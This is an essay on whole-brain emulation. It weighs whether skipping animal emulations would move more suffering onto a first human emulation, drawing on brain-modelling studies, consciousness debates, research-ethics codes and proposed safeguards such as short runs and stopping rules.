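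In *Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation*, Luppi, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2026) modelled the brains of 100 people without simulating neurons. They represented each brain region as a single mathematical oscillator and used diffusion MRI to determine which regions could influence each other. They then adjusted the strength of every connection to reproduce each person's functional connectivity. When regions could only increase each other's activity, the average correlation with the real pattern was 0.51. Allowing regions to suppress each other as well raised it to 0.74, and about a quarter of the connections became suppressive.

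Both versions used the same anatomical map, so the map alone did not determine how the regions influence each other. The better version doesn't identify the biological mechanism either. Luppi and colleagues stress that a suppressive connection in their model need not be an inhibitory one in the brain. It could come from long fibres that excite local inhibitory cells, from signal delays, or from the way blood flow responds to activity. The oscillators also scored higher on functional connectivity than the Fudan model with 20 billion neurons. The comparison is not quite fair, because Luppi's team fitted every connection to that measure, but it shows that a model can score well without simulating any neurons.

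Artificial neural networks can also predict fMRI activity without a map of anyone's wiring. Meta trained a model called TRIBE v2 on recordings from more than 700 people as they took in images, podcasts, videos and text, and reports that it reliably predicts activity in people who weren't in its training data. Thomas Serre of Brown University told The Brown Daily Herald (2026) that accurate predictions from such models don't mean their mechanisms match the brain's.

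The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports on a debate between neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether AI models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether doing so requires a model of the body. Even if these models prove very useful to neuroscience, a human emulation that predicted fMRI as well as they do would show only that it was as good as a model with no brain wiring.

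### What Stanford's digital twin could test

The largest planned source of whole-brain human data is at Stanford University. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the Stanford Digital Brain Project intends to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging over five years from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours each, and to train an AI model on the data. Private donors are funding the project, and the university would not disclose the amount.

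The team will use two scanners. A powerful MRI machine locates activity to within about a millimetre but is slow. A wearable helmet detects the magnetic fields of active neurons with millisecond timing but locates their source poorly. The first experiments, described in the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), combine films and sounds with tests of attention, memory and language. In early November 2026 the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants (Chan, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, 2026).

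The result will be a simulation in the sense used here, since the team will train it to match brain activity instead of deriving it from a scan of synapses. But the data could be very useful to anyone validating an emulation. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute plans to test its model on held-out conditions and on other groups' data, compare it with simpler models, and release the data and benchmarks. A team with a human emulation could run the same benchmarks. It could show its emulation the same films, calculate the signals the scanners would have picked up, and check whether they fell within the range recorded from 100 real people.

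The project's researchers also hypothesize that a model required to match both kinds of scan, and the participants' behaviour, will give a finer picture of brain activity than either scanner does, rivalling recordings from inside the brain. They could test this by comparing the model's predictions with such recordings from epilepsy patients. The fMRI results above are a reason to doubt the hypothesis, because many different patterns of firing would produce the same scans.

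One encouraging precedent comes from mice. Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that a digital twin of one mouse's visual cortex predicted the cell types of thousands of neurons and the connections between them, and that researchers checked these predictions against electron microscope images of the same mouse. So a model trained on activity can contain information about wiring. But the mouse model was trained on recordings of individual neurons, and the Stanford project's scanners will merge the signals of many thousands.

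Daniel Yamins, one of the project's scientists, told Chan that he wants to know where to disturb a diseased brain to make it healthy. The two scanners only measure the brain, so the team would need drugs or brain stimulation to check predictions about where to intervene. The project also could not test whether an emulation has the right synapses, ion channels or neuropeptides. Five years of laboratory visits would capture only a little of how a brain changes over a lifetime.

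That last problem applies to every emulation made from a preserved brain. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* describes a digital twin as a model of a specific living person that researchers keep updating with new measurements. Researchers could keep checking a twin against the person and correcting it, but for an emulation made from a dead brain they would have only the recordings made before death.

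If one of Stanford's participants later donated their brain for scanning, the team emulating it would have 140 hours of that person's own recordings as held-out data, and could check whether the emulation resembled that participant more than the other 99. The project has not announced this use of its recordings, which would be a human counterpart to training an animal before scanning it. But the check requires a running emulation, so it could reveal a fault in the first human emulation only after someone had switched it on.

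## The risk of creating a human emulation that suffers

On the direct route, the team would find the faults in its first human emulation by running it. If the emulation is conscious, it may feel those faults as pain, fear or confusion. The argument that this makes the direct route dangerous has four premises:

1. A sufficiently accurate human emulation could be conscious.
2. The first human emulations will contain errors.
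3. Some of those errors will cause distress.
4. Emulating animals first would expose many of the errors, so a team that skips the animals moves the distress to a human.

No human emulation exists to test these premises on, so the evidence for them comes from philosophical argument, people with brain damage, and the errors researchers already find in scans and models.

### Whether an emulation could be conscious

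Many philosophers think a state is a pain because of its causes and effects, such as the injury that triggers it and the urge to make it stop. If so, any system with the right causal organisation could be in pain, whatever its hardware. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2013) argues similarly in *Two Principles for Robot Ethics* that nothing in the concept of conscious experience ties it to biology. An emulation is a stronger candidate for feeling pain than most software, because its builders try to reproduce the causal organisation of a brain that was certainly conscious.

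The American philosopher John Searle disagreed, arguing that minds depend on the causal powers of biological tissue. He thought a program modelling a brain would no more have a mind than a program modelling a storm would be wet. An imagined critic in Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) makes the usual complaint that Searle insisted on these powers without ever explaining them. Searle's view also has the awkward consequence that the biological ingredient missing from an emulation has no influence on what people say about their pain, since an accurate emulation would complain of pain whenever the original person would have, and for the same internal reasons.

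This does not refute Searle, and no experiment available today could, so it is better to assign the premise a probability. *Digital Minds in 2025* reports a survey in which most experts gave at least a 50 per cent chance of conscious AI existing by 2050. The survey was about AI in general, and people who study digital minds are probably more open to the idea than other scientists, but the result is still some evidence that the probability is well above zero.

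A low probability that an emulation can suffer may be enough to warrant moral concern. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), Bradley and Saad hold that a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests. Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, made a similar proposal for animals in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), where he suggested judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. He told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer, so they should assume that an emulated animal may be as sentient as the real one.

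Caution about human emulations does not commit modellers to protecting every neural network they run, such as a ten-neuron test circuit, because a human emulation is far more complex. Sandberg wondered whether simple networks deserved concern after he switched off a computer one evening and realised that doing so had deleted one. He decided that the network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria he was squashing underfoot.

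A different objection is that an emulation might have to be accurate to be conscious at all, in which case a badly flawed one would feel nothing. Bradley and Saad's thought experiment about an emulation called Emma allows for this possibility. In it, a company that has already emulated flies, mice and monkeys builds Emma by averaging scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her processing is so incoherent that nobody can tell whether she is conscious. After the equivalent of several million years of trial and error, her mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis, and she becomes coherent only after another million or so.

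Emma is invented, but real patients show that the middle stage is possible. People with dementia, psychosis or severe brain injuries can have badly disordered brains and still be conscious. Human consciousness survives a good deal of damage, so many kinds of faults would probably impair an emulation without ending its experience.

### Whether the first attempts would contain errors

Metzinger asks readers to imagine an ethics committee reviewing an application to breed human infants with cognitive, emotional and perceptual deficits, because studying their development would be scientifically valuable. Any committee would refuse. Metzinger predicts that the first conscious machines would be in much the same position as those infants, half-deaf and half-blind with poor control of their bodies, because their engineers would make mistakes.

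The comparison is not exact, because the scientists in the story want the deficits and a team emulating a brain would want a healthy one. The team would also be copying a brain that already worked, whereas Metzinger's machines are new designs. But these differences matter less if the team can foresee the damage. Its members would already know about the missed synapses in human samples, the unfinished worm emulation and the way feedback loops magnify small errors.

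The tests on slices and synthetic tissue would remove many errors before anyone ran a human model, and a team could reasonably claim that its emulation would start in a much better state than Emma. But the first run could still have serious faults, because none of those tests involves a whole brain.

Metzinger's principle is that people should not deliberately create conscious suffering in artificial systems, or even risk it, unless they have good reasons. The exception could justify a human emulation that might, for example, lead to treatments for brain disease. Skipping animal emulations is harder to justify, since it would mainly save the team time.

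### Which errors would hurt

Too much excitation could cause seizure-like activity in an emulation. People usually lose consciousness when a seizure spreads through the whole brain, so an emulation with a severe fault of this kind might feel nothing. Seizures confined to one region can leave a person aware, and some cause intense fear. A slightly overexcited emulation might therefore suffer more than a severely overexcited one.

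An emulation might feel pain even if developers left pain receptors out of its virtual body. Sandberg and Bostrom would produce pain by activating simulated receptors when something pressed too hard on the body or was too hot, but people can feel pain without any signal from a pain receptor. Damage to the thalamus sometimes causes constant severe pain in a healthy part of the body, and many amputees feel pain in the missing limb. An emulation with a crude simulated body would lack most of the signals that the donor's brain received throughout life, and nobody knows whether this would hurt.

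An emulation that is awake seems almost certain to be confused. The donor's last memories might be of a hospital, and the emulation would find itself somewhere unfamiliar, in a body that did not respond properly. Sandberg and Bostrom expect new emulations to need time and effort to learn to use their bodies. In Emma's case, Bradley and Saad count confusion, mental impairment and painful memories as forms of suffering.

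Sensory isolation could distress an emulation even if its brain had no faults. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate virtual environment, which provides enough input for developers to test an emulation, from a convincing one, which the emulation could hardly tell from reality. A game engine that supplied only sight and sound might be adequate. A human might adapt to it, but would probably find it confining or short of stimulation. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a convincing environment when an emulation's long-term mental well-being is at stake.

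Giving a human emulation a rich virtual environment would add little to the computing it needs. By one estimate, a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, less than a thousandth of what the simplest spiking model of a human brain in that estimate needs. Limited computing power would therefore not justify keeping an emulation in a bare virtual room.

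Errors might also reduce distress. Some people with brain damage still notice pain but no longer mind it, and damage to the frontal lobes can leave a person indifferent to almost everything. Metzinger expects negative emotions to dominate in early machines because emotions reflect how well a system is regulating itself, and a badly built system will often fail. This argument depends on the parts that produce emotion working while other parts fail, but in an emulation the parts that produce emotion might be the faulty ones. We can therefore reasonably expect some errors to cause distress, but nobody can estimate how many.

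### Asking the emulation how it feels

A human emulation seems to have an advantage over an emulated mouse because it might be able to talk. Sandberg told Live Science that settling whether software can suffer may require asking a human emulation whether it is conscious and in pain. If this worked, a team that skipped animal emulations would learn about distress sooner than a team watching an emulated mouse.

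An emulation's answer to "are you conscious?" would be weak evidence, because an accurate emulation of someone who believed they were conscious would say yes whether or not it was. A respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies for possible revival, made a similar point that an accurate emulation of someone who looked forward to being emulated would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. Complaints of pain are more useful. If emulations can be conscious at all, an emulation's report that its leg hurts is the same kind of evidence as a patient's.

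But an emulation has to understand the question, form an answer and control a voice. Damage could remove any of these abilities and leave the pain. The best evidence that this can happen comes from patients who seem unresponsive after brain injuries. For *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), Bodien, Allanson and colleagues gave 353 adult patients at six centres instructions such as "imagine playing tennis" while recording their brain activity with functional MRI, EEG or both.

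| Patients | Number | Followed commands in their brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| Showed no response to commands at the bedside | 241 | 60 (25%) |
| Responded to commands at the bedside | 112 | 43 (38%) |

One in four patients who seemed unable to follow a command was following one. The second row is just as worrying for anyone hoping to detect distress from brain activity, because the scans missed 69 (62 per cent) of the patients known to be able to follow commands. Bodien and colleagues attribute this partly to the tasks, which require several minutes of concentration, and partly to analyses they designed to avoid false alarms.

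The share of unresponsive patients who followed commands ranged from 2 to 45 per cent between centres, which had recruited different patients and used different tasks. The 25 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an emulation would be aware but silent. Most of these patients had an injury that damaged a working brain, and an emulation's faults could follow a quite different pattern.

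In *Can she hear me?*, Hawkins (2026) describes a patient who failed a similar brain-scan test, later recovered enough to communicate, and reported that she had understood the task and tried to do it. Hawkins, who cares for such patients, recommends considering pain relief and presuming that they are conscious, even when the tests find nothing. She also warns against reducing suffering to pain, because a person who cannot communicate may be frightened or despairing.

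Emulation developers would have better data than doctors do. They could record every model neuron and rerun the same moment as often as they needed to study it. But they would struggle to tell which patterns meant distress. Recordings from volunteers and patients could show what pain looks like in an ordinary human brain, but a faulty emulation might have states that no human has had. Metzinger warns that the emotions of early machines could be intense and still go unrecognised.

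Emulating animals first would help researchers learn to detect suffering in an emulation, and there is no obvious substitute if they go straight to humans. Researchers can tell when a living mouse is in pain from its injuries, its posture and the effect of painkillers. They could look for the corresponding brain activity in an emulated mouse and test whether this way of detecting pain still worked when the emulation was faulty. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint written after Eon Systems announced its emulated fly, argues that emulation is turning digital suffering from a philosophical question into a measurable one. But any measurement has to be checked against independent evidence, and for pain, living animals come closest to providing it.

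### A formula for comparing the two routes

Both routes end with someone running a human emulation, and animal emulations may suffer too. Whether skipping the animals makes matters worse therefore depends on quantities that a simple formula can combine:

S = N × c × d × u × T × w

- N is the number of trial runs.
- c is the chance that the emulation is conscious.
- d is the chance that a run has a fault that would distress a conscious emulation.
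- u is the chance that nobody notices the distress.
- T is how long a run lasts, in hours as the emulation experiences them.
- w is the moral weight of an hour of the animal's distress, compared with 1 for a human's.

S is the expected amount of unnoticed suffering, in human-equivalent hours. The formula assumes that developers stop a run as soon as they notice distress. All the numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

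| Stage | N | c | d | u | T | w | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 | 50 |
| Monkey | 100 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Human, after the animals | 50 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total with animal stages** | | | | | | | **67** |
| **Human, direct route** | 500 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | **250** |

The direct team needs more human runs because it has to find its mistakes in the human model. Its emulations are also faulty more often, and their distress is harder to notice because a badly damaged emulation cannot talk. With these numbers, the direct route causes almost four times as much suffering as emulating animals first. Changing a single assumption can reverse this result.

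| Change | With animal stages | Direct route | Worse route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 250 | Direct |
| Only human emulations can be conscious | 2 | 250 | Direct |
| 5,000 mouse runs instead of 1,000 | 267 | 250 | Animal stages |
| Animal distress counts as much as human distress | 532 | 250 | Animal stages |
| Better tissue tests cut the direct route to 100 human runs | 67 | 50 | Animal stages |
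| Animal stages do nothing to improve the human emulation | 315 | 250 | Animal stages |

The result depends heavily on how much animal suffering matters, which is a moral question. Metzinger quotes the philosopher Peter Singer's view that similar suffering counts equally whoever feels it. On that view, the distress of thousands of mice is a serious objection to the standard plan. Someone who agrees with Singer can still doubt that a faulty mouse emulation suffers as much in an hour as a faulty human one, since the human may also understand its situation and dread what comes next.

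The fifth row is the best case for the direct route, but if better tests on tissue led to fewer faulty human runs, similar tests on mouse tissue would probably lead to fewer faulty mouse runs too. The last row is less plausible. The team would have to learn nothing about human emulations from the animal stages, even though mice, monkeys and humans share most of their cell types and the team would use the same scanning and tracing methods for all three.

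Scepticism about conscious software is a reason to worry less about emulation in general, but it does not favour either route, because c is the same in every row of the first table. Reducing c from 0.2 to 0.02 would divide both totals by ten and leave their ratio unchanged. The comparison would change only for someone who thinks that animal and human emulations differ in their chance of being conscious.

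If developers restart an identical emulation with identical inputs, it is unclear whether feeling the same pain again adds to the total suffering. *Replication Ethics* (2017) examines how much moral weight such copies should carry. Someone who thinks exact repeats count for less would use a smaller N, but few runs would be exact repeats, because developers who are correcting a model change something before each run.

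Running time can outweigh the other factors. A single year-long run (8,760 hours) on the direct route would add 438 to S with the same values of c, d and u, more than the 500 ten-hour runs combined. Running times could be far longer. Emma's creators, for example, test her for about ten million subjective years before letting customers use her, even though they emulated monkeys first. A careful animal programme followed by careless human testing could therefore cause far more suffering than a direct route with strict limits on running time.

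### What research ethics requires

American judges wrote *The Nuremberg Code* in 1947 as part of their verdict on Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. Under its third principle, researchers should base human experiments on the results of animal experiments and on knowledge of the problem they are studying. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964, last revised in 2024) asks for adequate laboratory work and, where appropriate, animal experiments.

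A direct team's recordings from mouse tissue might satisfy the wording of this requirement, since the judges were not thinking of emulated animals. But the requirement is meant to reveal dangers to a person before that person faces them, and recordings from slices cannot reveal a danger that appears only in a whole brain. The Code's second principle is also a problem for the direct team, because it rules out experiments on people when researchers could get the results another way. Emulating a mouse is another way to find at least some of the faults.

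The fifth principle of the Nuremberg Code forbids experiments that researchers have good reason to expect will kill or disable the subject, with a possible exception for experiments in which the physicians are themselves subjects. A scientist who volunteers to be scanned could use this exception only if the emulation counts as the same person as the scientist. Otherwise, the one who might wake up impaired is someone else, who did not volunteer.

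The validity of consent also depends on whether the emulation is a continuation of the donor or a new person. A donor can agree, before dying, to the scan, the emulation and the tests. If the emulation is a continuation of the donor, this agreement is rather like a patient's instructions for treatment after losing the ability to decide. But both codes also let a subject withdraw at any time, which an emulation that cannot communicate has no way to do. If the emulation is a new person, only the donor has consented on its behalf, and the donor will not feel the result.

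Donors could not be fully informed, because researchers do not know the risks. Under the Nuremberg Code, researchers must tell a volunteer about "all inconveniences and hazards reasonably to be expected". For a first human emulation, these could range from mild confusion to forms of suffering that nobody has experienced before. Sandberg compares having one's brain scanned for emulation to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

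A generic emulation makes the problem worse. Thousands of volunteers contributed scans to Emma, but none of them could consent for her, since she was not a copy of any of them. Organoid research raises the closest existing problem. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) includes what cell donors should know about the use of their cells among its core ethical questions. Organoid donors worry about what scientists might do with the tissue. Brain scan donors would also be agreeing to the creation of something that might have its own views on what scientists do to it.

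Choosing the first donor carefully would reduce the risk a little. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends someone of suitable age without brain injuries or mental disorders. A healthy brain would remove one source of distress, but it would not prevent errors in the scan or the model. A donor's enthusiasm is not much protection either, because the copies that need protecting are the damaged ones, and they might not share it.

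The Declaration of Helsinki has stricter rules for research on people who cannot consent. Someone with legal authority must consent for them. If the research is unlikely to benefit them, it may involve only minimal risk and burden. A trial run of a faulty emulation would benefit that emulation very little and expose it to more than minimal risk. Applying these rules to emulations would therefore rule out most early human runs on either route. It would restrict the direct route most, because the first emulations on that route would probably be the most impaired.

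### Whether American law would protect an emulation

The American rules known as the Common Rule cover only living individuals. Under their definition, as given in Stanford's *Human Subject*, a living person becomes a human subject when a researcher obtains information or biological samples by interacting with the person, or uses or generates private information or samples that identify the person.

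A living patient who donates tissue for slice experiments can therefore be a human subject, and so can a volunteer whose brain activity the team records before death. But according to CITI Program's *What Protections Apply to Deceased Individuals in Research?*, research that involves only dead people is not human subjects research under the Common Rule, although other laws and institutional policies may still apply.

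Lawyers for an emulation could argue that it is a living individual. To agree, a court would have to stretch the word "living" to cover a program with no metabolism, which the drafters clearly did not have in mind. Linssen and Koene think that an emulated person might have a claim to human rights, but a court or legislature would have to accept that claim, which could take longer than the first experiments.

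Read literally, the definition of a human subject could oddly include the donor's wife but exclude the emulation. If researchers ask the emulation about its life, it may tell them private facts about the wife, who is still alive. The researchers would then have generated identifiable private information about a living individual.

Even a better definition would leave a gap, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) applies the rule only to research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. The rule might not cover a company spending its own money, and a private company is a likely builder of the first human emulation. Gizmodo's coverage of Sandberg's work listed other dangers. Owners could copy, edit or instantly erase an emulation, thieves could make illegal copies, and nobody has decided whether an emulation has a right to run at normal speed so that it can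 talk with people outside.

Metzinger points out that possible conscious machines have no representative on any ethics committee or in any legal institution. Chomanski (2022) argues that the vulnerability of conscious emulations is a problem of institutional design more than of individual ethics. Both points suggest that, as a fairly modest first reform, review boards should have to treat any emulation of a whole human brain as a human subject, whoever funds it. Legislators could require this without deciding whether emulations are conscious.

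Bradley and Saad mention a 2024 study in which Jung and colleagues used a supercomputer to simulate brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease. Jung and colleagues remarked in passing that virtual experiments have none of the limits that apply to experiments on people. The remark was probably harmless for that model, but a team emulating a whole human brain could easily make the same assumption.

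### Shortening, anaesthetising and stopping runs

Short runs are the easiest safeguard. Cutting each run in the direct-route example from ten hours to six minutes would reduce S from 250 to 2.5. A slow computer would also help, by giving developers time to check the activity as it unfolded. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, which ran at 1/120th of natural speed, six minutes of experience would take 12 hours to compute.

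But an emulation that runs for only a few minutes may be terrified without having time to learn to speak through its new body. Short runs also cannot test sleep, new memories or errors that build up over weeks. A sensible plan would start with runs of a second or less and lengthen them only after the emulation had passed every test possible at the current length, though each extension would bring back some risk.

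Early tests could use partial models that leave out the parts of the brain most likely to produce suffering. An emulated retina, for example, is very unlikely to suffer. Sandberg suggests omitting the pain systems from emulated animals or giving them virtual painkillers, and developers could do the same for a human. Neither measure is reliable, because pain can arise in several parts of the brain and a painkiller works only if the model accurately reproduces the receptors it acts on. Omitting large parts of the brain might also leave the rest in a kind of sensory isolation, and an emulation without pain systems is not a complete test of the whole brain.

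Another option is to start the emulation under simulated anaesthesia. Developers could strengthen the inhibitory synapses as propofol does and check for seizures, silence and faulty feedback between the cortex and the thalamus before letting the emulation wake. Much of the first whole-brain test could then happen when conscious experience was least likely. However, the extra inhibition could hide overexcitation that would appear on waking. A faulty emulation might also respond to the simulated drug differently from a patient and remain aware.

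Stopping rules only work if the team sets them in advance and gives an outsider the power to enforce them. Under the Nuremberg Code, the scientist in charge must be ready to end an experiment that is likely to cause injury, but a scientist who has spent years building an emulation may be slow to notice its distress. An outside monitor could stop a run as soon as the emulation shows signs of a seizure or asks to stop, and could treat unexplained silence as a warning.

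A limit on the whole programme could change the comparison between the routes. If the monitor halted all human runs after ten had shown visible distress, the programme in the direct-route example would stop after about 40 runs, because a quarter of runs would show it (d × (1 − u) = 0.5 × 0.5). S would then be about 20, compared with 67 for the route with animal stages. However, the team would probably not have a working emulation, and would need to learn what had gone wrong from tissue or from animals. A company that had already paid tens of billions of dollars for the scan would be under great pressure to relax the limit.

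Agreeing in advance on when to shut down the emulation is the hardest safeguard to get right. Before the scan, a donor could list the conditions under which the team should stop the emulation, such as constant pain or an inability to communicate. Even if the instructions were clear, the emulation might disagree with them. It might ask to continue, and most people would think that its current wishes outweighed the donor's old ones. It might also want to continue but be unable to tell anyone.

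Sandberg thinks researchers may have a duty to care for brain-damaged emulations, and that it may be wrong to switch them off. BioEdge quotes his worry that this could leave "a large number of emulation 'patients'" that need resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. Bradley and Saad argue that deleting an emulation plausibly wrongs it even when it is badly impaired. They think the best defence of deleting it would be that its life was worse than its destruction, but the developers would have made its life that bad.

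Pausing an emulation avoids much of this dilemma, because a paused emulation presumably feels nothing and its developers can restart it later. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that storing the state of a human brain as a spiking network would take about 8,000 terabytes, or 10,000 if the model includes ion channels. Anyone who could build the emulation could afford that much storage, so developers would have no strong financial reason to delete a damaged emulation and could keep it until they knew how to repair it.

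It is unclear whether a repaired emulation would be the same person, especially if the repair replaced missing memories with guesses. Restoring an emulation from a backup made before a painful event would remove its memory of the pain, but the pain would still have occurred. Developers who treated the restored backup as proof that no harm had been done would lose the best reason to stop causing it.
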